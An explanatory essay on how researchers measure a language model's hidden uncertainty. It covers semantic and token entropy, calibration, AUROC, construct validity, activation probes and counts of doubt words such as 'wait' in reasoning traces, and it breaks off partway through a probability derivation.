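# Measuring a Language Model's Hidden Uncertainty: What Its Words Show and What Its Activations Add

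## What is a hidden epistemic state, and what does it mean to operationalise one?

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its wrong answers often read just like its correct ones, so it would help to know how strongly the computation behind an answer supports that answer. A model's *hidden epistemic state* ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge") is its internal estimate of how reliable its answer, or the reasoning it is currently writing, is. Researchers infer this state indirectly, either from the words the model produces or from the numbers it computes to produce them.

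A hidden epistemic state is a hypothesised quantity somewhere in a model's computation that rises and falls with the reliability of the model's answer or reasoning. The term does not imply that the model feels doubt. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model has one such quantity, several loosely related ones, or none.

### How a language model produces an answer

Before text reaches the network, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual size of a model's vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each token has its own vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the model passes these vectors through a dozen to more than a hundred layers in sequence. The vector the model computes for one token at one layer is called an *activation* or hidden state.

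A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out in one line:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately, while attention brings in information from elsewhere in the text. For the current token, attention computes a "query" vector, compares it with a "key" vector for each earlier token, and uses the resulting scores to take a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' "value" vectors. The keys and values are computed from the activations at those earlier positions, not from the words alone. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes attention at each layer as reading the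 internal vectors of all positions up to the current one. Whatever the model computed while processing the fifth word of a question is therefore available, in some form, at the fiftieth. Information does not flow from later positions to earlier ones.

After its last layer, the model turns the final activation into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software around the model then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. Values below 1 shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and values above 1 spread it more evenly. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers.

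Many recent models write at length before they answer. Developers train them with rewards for correct final answers in fields such as mathematics and coding, and the models learn to produce working first. This working is called the *reasoning trace*, and special markers separate it from the answer. It consists of ordinary tokens, so each line becomes input to the lines that follow. It often contains remarks such as "Wait, is that correct?", and much of the research on hidden epistemic states starts from those remarks.

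### Five quantities under one name

Suppose someone asks a model ten times, each time in a new conversation, what year the lighthouse at Carrow Point was first lit. (The lighthouse and the replies are invented.) Six replies give 1874, three give 1847 and one gives 1862, all without a hedge such as "probably" or "I think". How uncertain the model is depends on which of five things "uncertain" refers to.

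One is the spread of probability over the next token. At the start of a reply, the model may divide its probability among "The", "It" and "In", which is unrelated to any uncertainty about lighthouses. A few words later, just before the year, the spread may reflect uncertainty about the date. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) write in *Semantic Uncertainty* that a model is "not uncertain in any important sense" when it wavers between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital".

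The spread over the final answer measures how the model's probability divides among 1874, 1847 and 1862, regardless of phrasing. The model clearly does waver between these years, but the spread still describes its behaviour and can differ from the probability that the answer is right. If the web pages in the training data all repeated the same misprint, the model might answer 1874 ten times out of ten and be wrong every time. For this reason, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) limits its claims to "confabulations", wrong answers that change with the random seed. Its method does not catch errors that a model has learned and repeats consistently.

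Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, write $Z_t$ for the model's internal assessment, at step $t$ of a trace, of how reliable its reasoning has been so far. They distinguish this from $H(Y \mid s_t)$, the spread over the answer given the text so far. Suppose a trace works out the lighthouse's date from a keeper's retirement in 1904 after thirty years' service, but gets the subtraction wrong. Every continuation may then lead to the same wrong year, so the spread over answers is narrow even though the reasoning is bad. Kim and colleagues call this pattern silent divergence, and report that it is the main way in which ordinary models, those without special training in reasoning, fail at mathematics. The spread can also be wide when the reasoning is good, as it is two lines into a sound derivation, because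 the work is not finished.

Finally, the question itself may be ambiguous. If Carrow Point has had two lighthouses, one from 1847 and one from 1874, then some of the disagreement among the ten replies comes from the question. This is usually called *aleatoric* uncertainty, as opposed to *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, study it in medicine, where people ask whether they can take ibuprofen for pain without mentioning what sort of pain or anything about their health. Medical knowledge can't settle that question without more detail from the patient. The researchers had a language model rewrite clear examination questions as vague ones on the same topic, producing pairs that differ mainly in ambiguity.

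A model's hidden epistemic state is its internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right and how reliable its reasoning is. This estimate can be wrong, so it is distinct from the actual probability and reliability. The spread over tokens, the spread over answers and the wording of the question can each be evidence about the hidden state or a source of confusion, depending on the case.

### Computing the spread

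The standard measure of spread is entropy. For a set of possible outcomes with probabilities $p(s)$,

$$H = -\sum_{s} p(s) \log p(s)$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it is highest, at $\log k$, when $k$ outcomes are equally likely. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, applies the formula to meanings instead of strings of words. The method samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model usually makes that judgement. In the original work, the second model's judgements matched hand labels on 92.7% of pairs from one set of trivia questions and 95.5% of pairs from a set of conversational questions.

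Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the gain with a question about the capital of France. If a model puts probability 0.5 on "Paris", 0.4 on "Rome" and 0.1 on "London", the entropy is 0.94, using natural logarithms. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings drops to 0.33.

When a model's probabilities are not available, Farquhar and colleagues simply use the share of samples in each group. For the lighthouse the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

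$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

Three equally frequent answers would have given 1.10, so the replies are fairly close to an even three-way split. The figure also depends on how the replies are grouped. If the six replies with 1874 came in three wordings, used three times, twice and once, and the replies with 1847 all used the same words, counting strings instead of years would raise the figure to 1.50. The extra 0.60 would reflect only differences in wording.

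Semantic entropy is usually estimated from ten samples, which tends to give too low a figure because a small sample misses rare answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed this on five models and tried corrections from ecology, where biologists estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The corrections depend mainly on the number of answers that appeared exactly once. In the lighthouse example, one of the ten replies is such an answer, which suggests that the sample covers about nine tenths of what the model would produce. An established correction based on that estimate raises the entropy from 0.90 to about 1.06. In their tests, McCabe and colleagues' own variant came closer than this correction to the semantic entropy from 100 samples, which they used as the target because the true value is unknown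 for any real model.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define verbal uncertainty as one minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer. "Hmm, maybe 1874" therefore scores higher than "1874". They ask another language model to score each sampled answer, then average the scores. The ten replies about the lighthouse contain no hedging, so their average would be close to zero. The model sounds nearly certain, even though the spread of its answers indicates that it is not.

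This pattern is common in real data. On trivia questions, Ji and colleagues found many wrong answers with high semantic entropy and confident wording, and the two measures correlated only moderately across questions. They can also disagree in the other direction. A model that replies "I don't know" ten times out of ten produces a single group of answers, so its semantic entropy is zero. Semantic entropy alone would rank it with models that are sure, even though its words express as much doubt as possible.

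### Calibration and AUROC

Researchers often judge a score of this kind by two standards. One is *calibration*, the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If we treat the 60% share for 1874 as the model's confidence in that year, we need many questions, say a thousand, to check whether the figure is calibrated. Across the questions where the leading answer took six samples of ten, about 60% of the leading answers should be correct. Entropy is not a probability, so it must be converted before it can be checked this way.

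*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. If the positives are wrong answers and the score is entropy, an AUROC of 1 means that every wrong answer has higher entropy than every right one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose the model answers four questions. It gets the lighthouse question wrong with entropy 0.90, gets another wrong with entropy 0 because it has learned a misprint, and gets two right with entropies 0.33 and 0. That makes four pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The lighthouse answer has higher entropy than both right answers, and the misprint answer has lower entropy than one and the same entropy as the other. The AUROC is therefore 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625. Farquhar and colleagues report an average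 AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over thirty combinations of model and task, against 0.691 for entropy over token sequences.

A score can meet one standard and fail the other. If you halve every confidence a well-calibrated model reports, the ranking and therefore the AUROC stay the same, but the confidences become badly calibrated.

More important here, both standards compare a score with correctness, which is different from the hidden epistemic state. A model that has learned a misprint may have no internal sign of a problem. A perfect measure of its hidden state would then rate the misprint as reliable, which would lower the measure's AUROC. A high AUROC makes a score useful for catching errors, but more evidence is needed to show that the score measures what the model internally treats as reliable.

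### Operationalisation and construct validity

*Operationalising* an unobserved quantity means choosing an observable procedure to stand in for it. For a model's uncertainty, the procedure could be computing semantic entropy over ten samples, having a judge rate the wording, counting words such as "wait" and "maybe" in a reasoning trace, or reading the output of a probe (a small classifier trained on activations). Each procedure requires several smaller decisions. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the model gave a launch date sometimes as 1 October 1998 and sometimes as just 1998. Their step for grouping answers by meaning treated these as different, so the method reported uncertainty where, for most purposes, there was none.

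Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier with anxiety and intelligence, which also can't be observed directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called this kind of postulated attribute a construct and asked what could justify interpreting a test score as a measure of it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the evidence supports that interpretation. They argued that the question arises whenever no single outside criterion is good enough to define the attribute.

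Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, 0.55 with how much his thinking is disrupted by painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. None of these is anxiety itself, but agreement among such different indicators is some evidence that the test measures it. The test might instead measure academic ambition, but then its scores should be related to social class, vocational aims and values, and they are almost unrelated to them. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend experiments that deliberately change the attribute and check whether the score changes too.

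A measure of a hidden quantity should agree with other measures of that quantity, should not vary with unrelated things, and should change when the quantity changes. For example, if a count of doubt words measures a language model's uncertainty, it should rise and fall with other measures, such as semantic entropy, on the same questions. It should not depend on whether developers trained the model to write chattily, and it should rise when an experimenter removes a fact the model needs for the answer.

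Some old warnings about testing people also apply to language models. Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of reasoning skill whose scores depended heavily on a tendency to tick "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item was about. A language model with a habit of hedging, or of never hedging, poses the same problem. They also note that if coaching improves a pupil's test score but not the pupil's schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of ability. Similarly, training a model to write "maybe" more often could raise its score for doubt without changing anything else about its answers.

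This sort of checking has gone fairly well in one case from research on activations. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount an experiment by Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. A pattern of activation responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures, and it reached full strength only for that bridge. When the experimenters forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. But while anyone can see whether a prompt mentions the bridge, nobody can see from a prompt how reliable the model takes its answer to be, so a candidate measure of doubt has to be checked against other indirect measures.

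When those measures disagree, as the wording and the spread do for the lighthouse, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is at fault. According to Cronbach and Meehl, the test may be bad, the theory behind it may be wrong, or the experiment may have been poor. But they also thought a measure could become better than the standard first used to check it. People first judged temperature by touch, which is very fallible. They came to trust the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch and behaved far more regularly, giving nearly the same melting points every time.

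A measure can also be valid for one purpose and not for another, because researchers validate the inference they draw from a score, not the score itself. A count of how often "wait" appears might support conclusions about one model's uncertainty in algebra but not about another model's uncertainty in history. The same applies to measures based on activations. In *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, a proposal for making people's reasoning with AI more stable, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) caution that the internal signals linked to unreliable answers are so far probabilistic and vary with the model and the task.

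## Why can a model's uncertainty not be observed directly?

Anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters have been published, and print every number it computes. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers in each activation, or about 131,000 numbers for every token. A researcher can inspect all of them, but they have no labels to show what they mean or which ones reflect uncertainty.

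This is why Kim and colleagues call the model's assessment of its own reasoning a latent variable, because researchers have to infer it. They can't check the inference against a gold label, an independently known value. Someone building a cat detector can check its results by looking at the photographs, but nobody has a comparable record of how uncertain a model was about an answer. In *Position*, a critique of current uncertainty measures, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) call this the "judge problem". If a model states 80% confidence, there is no outside standard for what figure it should have stated.

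Companies offer closed models only as a service, so outside researchers can't see the activations either. They see the text and sometimes a few token probabilities. Often they can only sample several replies and measure how similar the replies are.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four places where a researcher can look for uncertainty: the updates that individual components add to an activation, the activation itself, the token probabilities, and the distribution over meanings. Each can in principle be computed from the one before, but each step loses information. For example, two activations that point in the same direction but differ in length give the same token probabilities. In an illustration with a very small Qwen model, the sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, while the activation lay close to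 a direction associated with uncertainty. The activation therefore contained information that the answers did not, but researchers first had to establish which direction to associate with uncertainty.

Probabilities and words don't have this problem, because we already know what they mean. That makes it tempting to treat them as direct readings.

### Entropy over the next token

A model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the entropy of that distribution is easy to obtain, but it measures only uncertainty about the next token. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) ranks the tokens in reasoning traces by entropy. The lowest 60% contribute almost nothing to the total entropy, and the high-entropy tokens are mainly transition words.

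Entropy also compresses a whole distribution into one number, so it can be slightly higher when a model is nearly certain of one token than when it is evenly split between two. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that puts probability 0.95 on "the" and spreads the rest evenly. In another of the paper's cases, the model is split evenly between "the" and "a". With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.74 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

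Kim and colleagues measured token entropy on AIME24, the 2024 problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. In both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base, entropy fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions, meaning that next-word predictions became more certain in both cases. However, the evidence is a plot of average curves without statistics, and curves that look alike on average can still differ in ways that help predict errors.

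Grünefeld and colleagues looked for such differences. They ran five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles. At every token they computed the entropy over the vocabulary and two further quantities:

$$U_C = p(1-p), \qquad U_E \approx \lVert \nabla_\theta\, p \rVert^2$$

$U_C$ depends only on the probability $p$ of the chosen token, and it differs between the two cases above, at about 0.05 and 0.25. $U_E$ is the squared length of the gradient of $p$ with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$, and it indicates how much $p$ would change if training had produced slightly different parameters. The researchers computed each of the three quantities for both the next token and the model's eventual answer, which gives six curves per trace. They summarised each curve by its average over the first quarter,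 the middle half and the last quarter of the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these 30 features whether the final answer was right.

On GSM8K, the classifier reached an AUROC between 0.727 and 0.807, depending on the model. With only the first 300 tokens, it reached as high as 0.801. Next-token entropy alone, summarised by its five features, gave 0.684 to 0.788. So the entropy curve contains usable information, even though the average curves for correct and incorrect traces overlapped and fell in a similar way, much as Kim and colleagues had found. On ProntoQA, Llama 3.1 reached 0.799, but Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 were close to chance at 0.550 and 0.519.

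The curve is still only indirect evidence of uncertainty, because the classifier had to learn from answers already marked right or wrong, separately for each model and dataset, and the pattern it could use varied. In the model-by-model analysis, uncertainty generally fell less in incorrect traces, although the paper's discussion section describes the opposite. Correct traces followed straighter lines in Llama 3.1, but incorrect ones did in the models trained for reasoning. Most measures were higher on incorrect traces, but $U_E$ for the final answer was lower, as if the training data supported the wrong answers better than the right ones.

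In one pair of traces, the model was asked how much more likely one outcome of some die rolls was than another. The expected answer was the difference, 25%, but in the incorrect trace the model chose the ratio and answered 200%. At that choice, the uncertainty signal rose to about 2.4 times the level around it, which looks like doubt about the choice. But the largest peaks in both traces came at the opening and at the "Final Answer" heading, and Grünefeld and colleagues attribute those peaks to how the text divides into tokens.

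### When falling entropy means progress

Two other papers find a clearer difference between correct and incorrect responses than Kim and colleagues did. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, *REWIND* (2026) reports an average token entropy of 0.177 for correct responses and 0.371 for incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.746. On AIME24 itself, *ERR+* (2026) uses models trained for reasoning and finds sharper declines in correct traces than in incorrect ones.

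The choice of models may explain the conflict. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) point out that entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities, while correctness depends on an outside answer. They prove that entropy can fall without a gain in correctness. In the invented lighthouse example, the model gives probabilities of 0.6 for 1874, 0.3 for 1847 and 0.1 for 1862. If 1847 is right and faulty reasoning shifts the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, entropy over the answers drops from 0.90 to 0.39, but the probability of the right year also drops, from 0.3 to 0.05.

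Whether falling entropy usually means progress seems to depend on training. Across sixteen open-weight models, Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues found no reliable link in base models, which have had only the initial training on large amounts of text. The link generally strengthened with later training on instructions and reasoning, and it could weaken when tasks were too hard for the model. Kim and colleagues' two models lacked that later training, and neither solved more than about one in six AIME24 problems. Consistent with this pattern, *InfoDensity* (2026) reports falling entropy in correct traces across five models and four datasets, with a weaker fall for two Qwen3 base models on two of the harder datasets. I expect Kim and colleagues' result to hold for similar models and problems, but not much beyond them.

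Uncertainty can also be measured as the spread over possible answers instead of over the next word. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, interrupted a reasoning trace after each step, sampled five short completions and computed the entropy of their answers. Traces in which this entropy fell at every step ended in correct answers more often, but the total size of the fall did not predict correctness. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated the study with four models and a preregistered analysis plan. For Zhao's main model, traces with steadily falling entropy were correct more often by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500.

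The other half of Zhao's result held up less well. The size of the fall was unrelated to correctness on GSM8K (a rank correlation of −0.02) but clearly related to it on MATH-500 (0.41). In all eight combinations of model and dataset, the entropy at the last step alone ranked answers better than the yes-or-no test for a steady fall. Whether a trace shows a steady fall also depends on where the researcher divides it into steps. In a model trained on reasoning traces, only about one trace in a hundred passed the test.

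### Correctness

A benchmark's answer key cannot supply gold labels for a model's uncertainty, because correctness is a fact about the answer and the world. Suppose a model guesses on 200 four-option questions it knows nothing about and gets about 50 right. A perfect measure of its hidden epistemic state would rate all 200 answers as unreliable, but an evaluation against correctness would count the 50 lucky guesses as the measure's mistakes. The opposite mismatch occurs when a model has learned a misprint and is sure of a wrong answer.

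Chen and colleagues discuss a version of the objection that uncertainty concerns what a model believes, so a good measure should show high confidence when the model firmly holds a false belief. They reply that such a measure is little use as a safeguard, and that people who deploy models need to know which answers are wrong. That reply is fair for someone choosing an error detector. They also accept that measuring a model's belief has value for research, and for that purpose the objection seems right to me.

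Correctness labels also contain errors. Exact comparison with a reference answer rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so researchers use word-overlap rules or ask another language model to judge. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) compares seven such procedures on four datasets and shows that their mistakes can distort the ranking of uncertainty measures. This happens when the mistakes correlate with an uncertainty score. For instance, if a judge wrongly rejects long answers and the score rises with length, the score will look better at finding errors than it is.

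### Sampling and asking

Sampling can estimate uncertainty without an answer key, but semantic entropy is low both when a model repeats the same wrong answer and when it always declines to answer.

In an example that Ji and colleagues give from a trivia set, Llama 3.1 was asked which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding (the Clangers did). It replied ten times that it had no information, so the semantic entropy was 0.00. On a question about a famous piece from the opera *The Tsar Sultan*, the model's most likely reply also declined to name one, but its ten samples included several invented pieces and composers. The entropy was 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. The two main replies express similar ignorance, but their entropy scores are at opposite ends of the scale. Ji and colleagues call the low score for consistent refusals an artifact of using semantic entropy as a proxy for uncertainty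 about meaning. Such refusals made up 1.4% of responses on that trivia set, but 31.0% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

The spread of the replies also depends on the temperature set in the sampling software. As the temperature approaches zero, the replies become identical and their entropy falls to zero. But the activations that the model computes while reading the question are the same at any temperature, so the entropy can't be a direct reading of the state they contain.

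The remaining option is to ask the model how sure it is. In a common version called P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence. This is again a next-token probability, from a new run on a new prompt, so it can shift with the wording of the question. If the researcher asks for a percentage instead, the reply is more generated text. We can't tell from either reply alone whether it draws on the same internal information that produced the original answer or reflects what people usually write when someone asks whether they are sure.

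### Working without a gold label

Measures based on activations face the same difficulty. Liang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether answers were correct, adding information from one stage of the computation at a time. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.871 with the distribution over meanings, 0.884 after adding token probabilities, 0.908 after then adding activations, and 0.910 after adding the updates from individual components. The gain from internal information was small overall, though activations helped most with errors the model made confidently.

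Those probes learned to predict correctness, which they could do without detecting any self-assessment by the model. Models make more mistakes about obscure subjects, so a probe could predict errors from the obscurity of a question's subject if the activations represent it. An AUROC of 0.908 could result from either this or an internal estimate of reliability. Semantic entropy and the model's stated confidence would also be imperfect targets for training the probe.

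*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "proxy failure" for an uncertainty score that carries little information about correctness, which pushes its AUROC towards 0.5. Such a result is also ambiguous, because the score may be a bad measure of the model's state or a good measure of a state that has little to do with being right on those questions.

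Even without a gold label for uncertainty, a score that ranks a model's errors well can help catch that model's errors on similar questions. Claims about the hidden state also need different indicators to agree, as Cronbach and Meehl looked for in psychological tests. The indicators here have different weaknesses, since luck affects correctness, temperature affects sampling, and prompt wording affects self-report. If a candidate measure tracks all three indicators on the same questions, a common internal cause becomes a better explanation than a fault in any one of them.

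Different measures of uncertainty can disagree about which questions a model is uncertain about. Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer school science questions and listed the 10% that each method rated most uncertain. The lists from semantic entropy and P(True) shared about 15% of their entries (a Jaccard index of 0.08), when two random lists would share 10%. Anyone who says a model "was uncertain" about a particular question therefore needs to say which measure they used.

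## How are phrases such as "wait" and "maybe" turned into a measurement?

Counting doubt words in a reasoning trace requires only the text, so it takes much less computation than sampling ten answers or training a probe. The result depends on which words are on the list, how a program matches them, and how often they actually express doubt. Kim and colleagues study *epistemic verbalization*, passages in which a model expresses doubt about its own reasoning. They call the words they count as signs of it *epistemic tokens*, and their list has changed between versions of their work.

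### From self-corrections to a word list

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, lists thirteen words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely", "guess", "sure", "correct" and "check". A later revision uses nine words, derived from data in four steps.

1. The researchers collect reasoning traces from four models and keep only those that ended in the right answer.
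2. GPT-5, an OpenAI model acting as a judge, finds the self-corrections in each trace.
3. The judge sorts them into two kinds. An evidence-based correction responds to something concrete in the trace, such as two calculations that give different values for the same quantity. A suspicion-based correction starts with a doubt, before anything written down has shown the step to be wrong.
4. The judge extracts the words that signal the doubt in each suspicion-based correction.

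The third step matters because a contradiction in the text could be enough to explain a correction based on it. A suspicion without written evidence is therefore more likely to be a sign of the hidden epistemic state.

The four models produced 782 suspicion-based corrections, between 138 and 256 each. "Wait" was a trigger in 73.0% of them, "maybe" in 32.9% and "actually" in 12.4%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one correction can have several triggers, as in "Wait, maybe I dropped a sign."

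Kim and colleagues treat the words as "imperfect but practical indicators" of where a model is probably expressing uncertainty, not as the mechanism. They note that people and models can express doubt in many other ways. When they stopped models from writing the listed words, for instance, the models used substitutes such as "hold on".

Keeping only traces with right answers makes it more likely that the corrections were real, but it also excludes doubts from failed traces, which may be worded differently. Suppose (with invented numbers) that successful traces contain 100 doubts, 73 of them with "wait", and failed traces contain 300 doubts, 90 of them with "wait". The failed traces might more often use phrases such as "this is getting messy" or "I don't see how to continue". "Wait" would then appear in 73% of the doubts the researchers examined but only 41% of all doubts. The procedure also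 leaves out doubts in successful traces that did not lead to a correction. Both gaps matter if the aim is to detect uncertainty, since a model that is uncertain and stays stuck is an important case.

The judge can also miss a correction, misclassify it or pick the wrong trigger. If it got each of these three steps right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right for only about 73% of corrections.

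### Why "wait" is 73% of one list and 12% of another

The same group's companion paper, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), drops "guess", "sure" and "correct" from the original thirteen words, leaving ten. Self-distillation is a training method in which a model learns from its own outputs after seeing extra information such as the solution. An appendix supports the choice of words with a much larger sample of 9,600 traces, in which eight models from four families each solved 600 mathematics problems twice. GPT-5 copied out every passage that expressed uncertainty or doubt and named one short trigger for each. It returned over 99,000 passages, about ten per trace.

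In this sample "wait" accounts for only 12.1% of triggers in the Qwen3 family. The two percentages answer different questions:

| | Revised list of nine | List of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | Right answers only | All traces |
| Passages | Suspicion-based self-corrections | Any expression of doubt, including hedging |
| Triggers per passage | One or more | Exactly one |
| "wait" | 73.0% of passages | 12.1% of common triggers (Qwen3) |
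| "maybe" | 32.9% of passages | 37.9% of common triggers (Qwen3) |

The one-trigger rule explains part of the difference. In "Wait, maybe I dropped a sign", both words count under the first method, but under the second GPT-5 has to choose one. The kind of passage probably matters too. "Maybe the triangle is isosceles" counts as hedging, but it doesn't correct anything, so it wouldn't normally begin with "wait".

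The percentages in the list of ten also seem to be shares of only the fifteen most common triggers in each family. The appendix lists those fifteen, and each family's percentages add up to 100, apart from rounding.

The paper's main evidence for its list is that the ten words cover 75% to 93% of occurrences among the fifteen most common phrases in each model family. Adding up the entries that contain a listed word gives about 75% for the DeepSeek family, 80% for Qwen3, 85% for QwQ and 93% for OLMo. Phrases such as "let me check" and "but wait" count as covered because they contain a listed word. The largest omission is "I think", which makes up 13.0% of the common triggers for DeepSeek and 7.0% for Qwen3. Coverage of all 99,000 passages could well be lower, because a short list tends to miss unusual wordings.

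The appendix also gives weaker support for three of the ten words. "Actually", "likely" and "alternatively" reach the top fifteen only in the OLMo family, so for the other three families, the table supports a list of the remaining seven words better than the full list.

*TrigReason* (2026), a method for deciding when a small model should hand its reasoning over to a larger one, built its list of hesitation phrases from 960 traces by two small models. A larger model marked the steps that showed hesitation or stagnation. The researchers then counted frequent word sequences in those steps and manually kept only the expressions that consistently conveyed hesitation in context. This manual selection removes some ambiguous words, but it relies on the researchers' judgement of what counts as consistent.

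No single list of phrases will suit every model. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced "wait" through the training of many open models and found that it usually comes from the training data. One of these models, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, was trained on reasoning traces, like many others, but it writes "wait" only 0.2 times per thousand tokens and opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. A researcher who counted only "wait" would conclude that this model hardly ever expresses doubt.

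### From a list to a number

The self-distillation paper turns its list into a score by adding up the occurrences. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of ten words and $y$ is a response, then

$$E(y) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \text{count}(t, y)$$

A response with five uses of "wait", two of "maybe" and one of "check" has $E(y) = 8$. Each occurrence has the same weight, whether it marks doubt about the whole approach or introduces a minor aside.

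Longer responses have more room for listed words, so $E(y)$ also depends on length. Kim and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 fairly hard mathematics problems. Its responses averaged 13,054 tokens and an $E(y)$ of 182.5. When the prompt also contained a full solution, the averages fell to 1,873 tokens and 8.8. The count fell by 95%, but the rate fell by only about two thirds, from 14.0 to 4.7 per thousand tokens. The count is a valid measure of how much doubt vocabulary the model produced in total, and the rate is a valid measure of how densely it used that vocabulary.

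A rate still depends on sampling settings such as temperature. Kou and colleagues counted "wait" in a version of OLMo-3 trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. The model wrote the word 12.4 times per thousand tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6. They therefore compare rates only between versions of a model under the same settings.

Matching rules also affect the number. A program that looks for strings of letters will find "sure" in every "measure", a common word in geometry. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which counts hedges in models' explanations of moral verdicts, matches whole words so that "maybe" does not also count as "may". It also ignores a match if "not", "never" or a similar word appears in the three tokens before it. That rule makes sense for phrases like "not clearly", but it would cause errors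 with the original thirteen-word list. It would ignore the "sure" in "I'm not sure", which expresses doubt, and count the one in "Sure, that works", which doesn't.

A word's position in a sentence can help distinguish its different uses. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for markers such as "wait", "but" and "check" only in the first three words of a sentence, on the grounds that "wait" or "actually" in mid-sentence often has nothing to do with reconsideration. It reports the fraction of sentences that open with a marker, so a sentence like "Wait, wait, wait" counts only once.

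The categories may also differ. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to infer the best explanation for some evidence, counts "probably" and "I suspect" but also "approximately", "roughly", "often" and "typically". In a calculation, "approximately 3.14" indicates rounding. "Swans are typically white" is a claim about swans that a model could write with complete confidence. The count therefore measures qualified language in general, not only a model's doubt about its own reasoning.

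### The inversion problem

The 73.0% figure is the share of doubtful passages that contain "wait". Anyone who counts "wait" to detect doubt needs the share of uses of "wait" that express doubt. The two can be very different, just as most professional basketball players are tall but few tall people play professionally.

Suppose a set of traces contains 1,000 passages, of which 100 express doubt, and "wait" appears in 73 of those 100. Suppose also that it appears in 18 of the other 900 passages. Of the 91 passages with "wait", 80% then express doubt, and the word is a good sign. But if it appears in 270 of the other 900, only 73 of 343 passages with "wait" express doubt, or 21%. The 73% figure is the same in both cases. In general,

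$$P(\text{doubt} \mid \text{wait}) = \frac{P(\text{wait} \mid \text{doubt})\; P(\text{doubt})}{P(\text{wait})}$$

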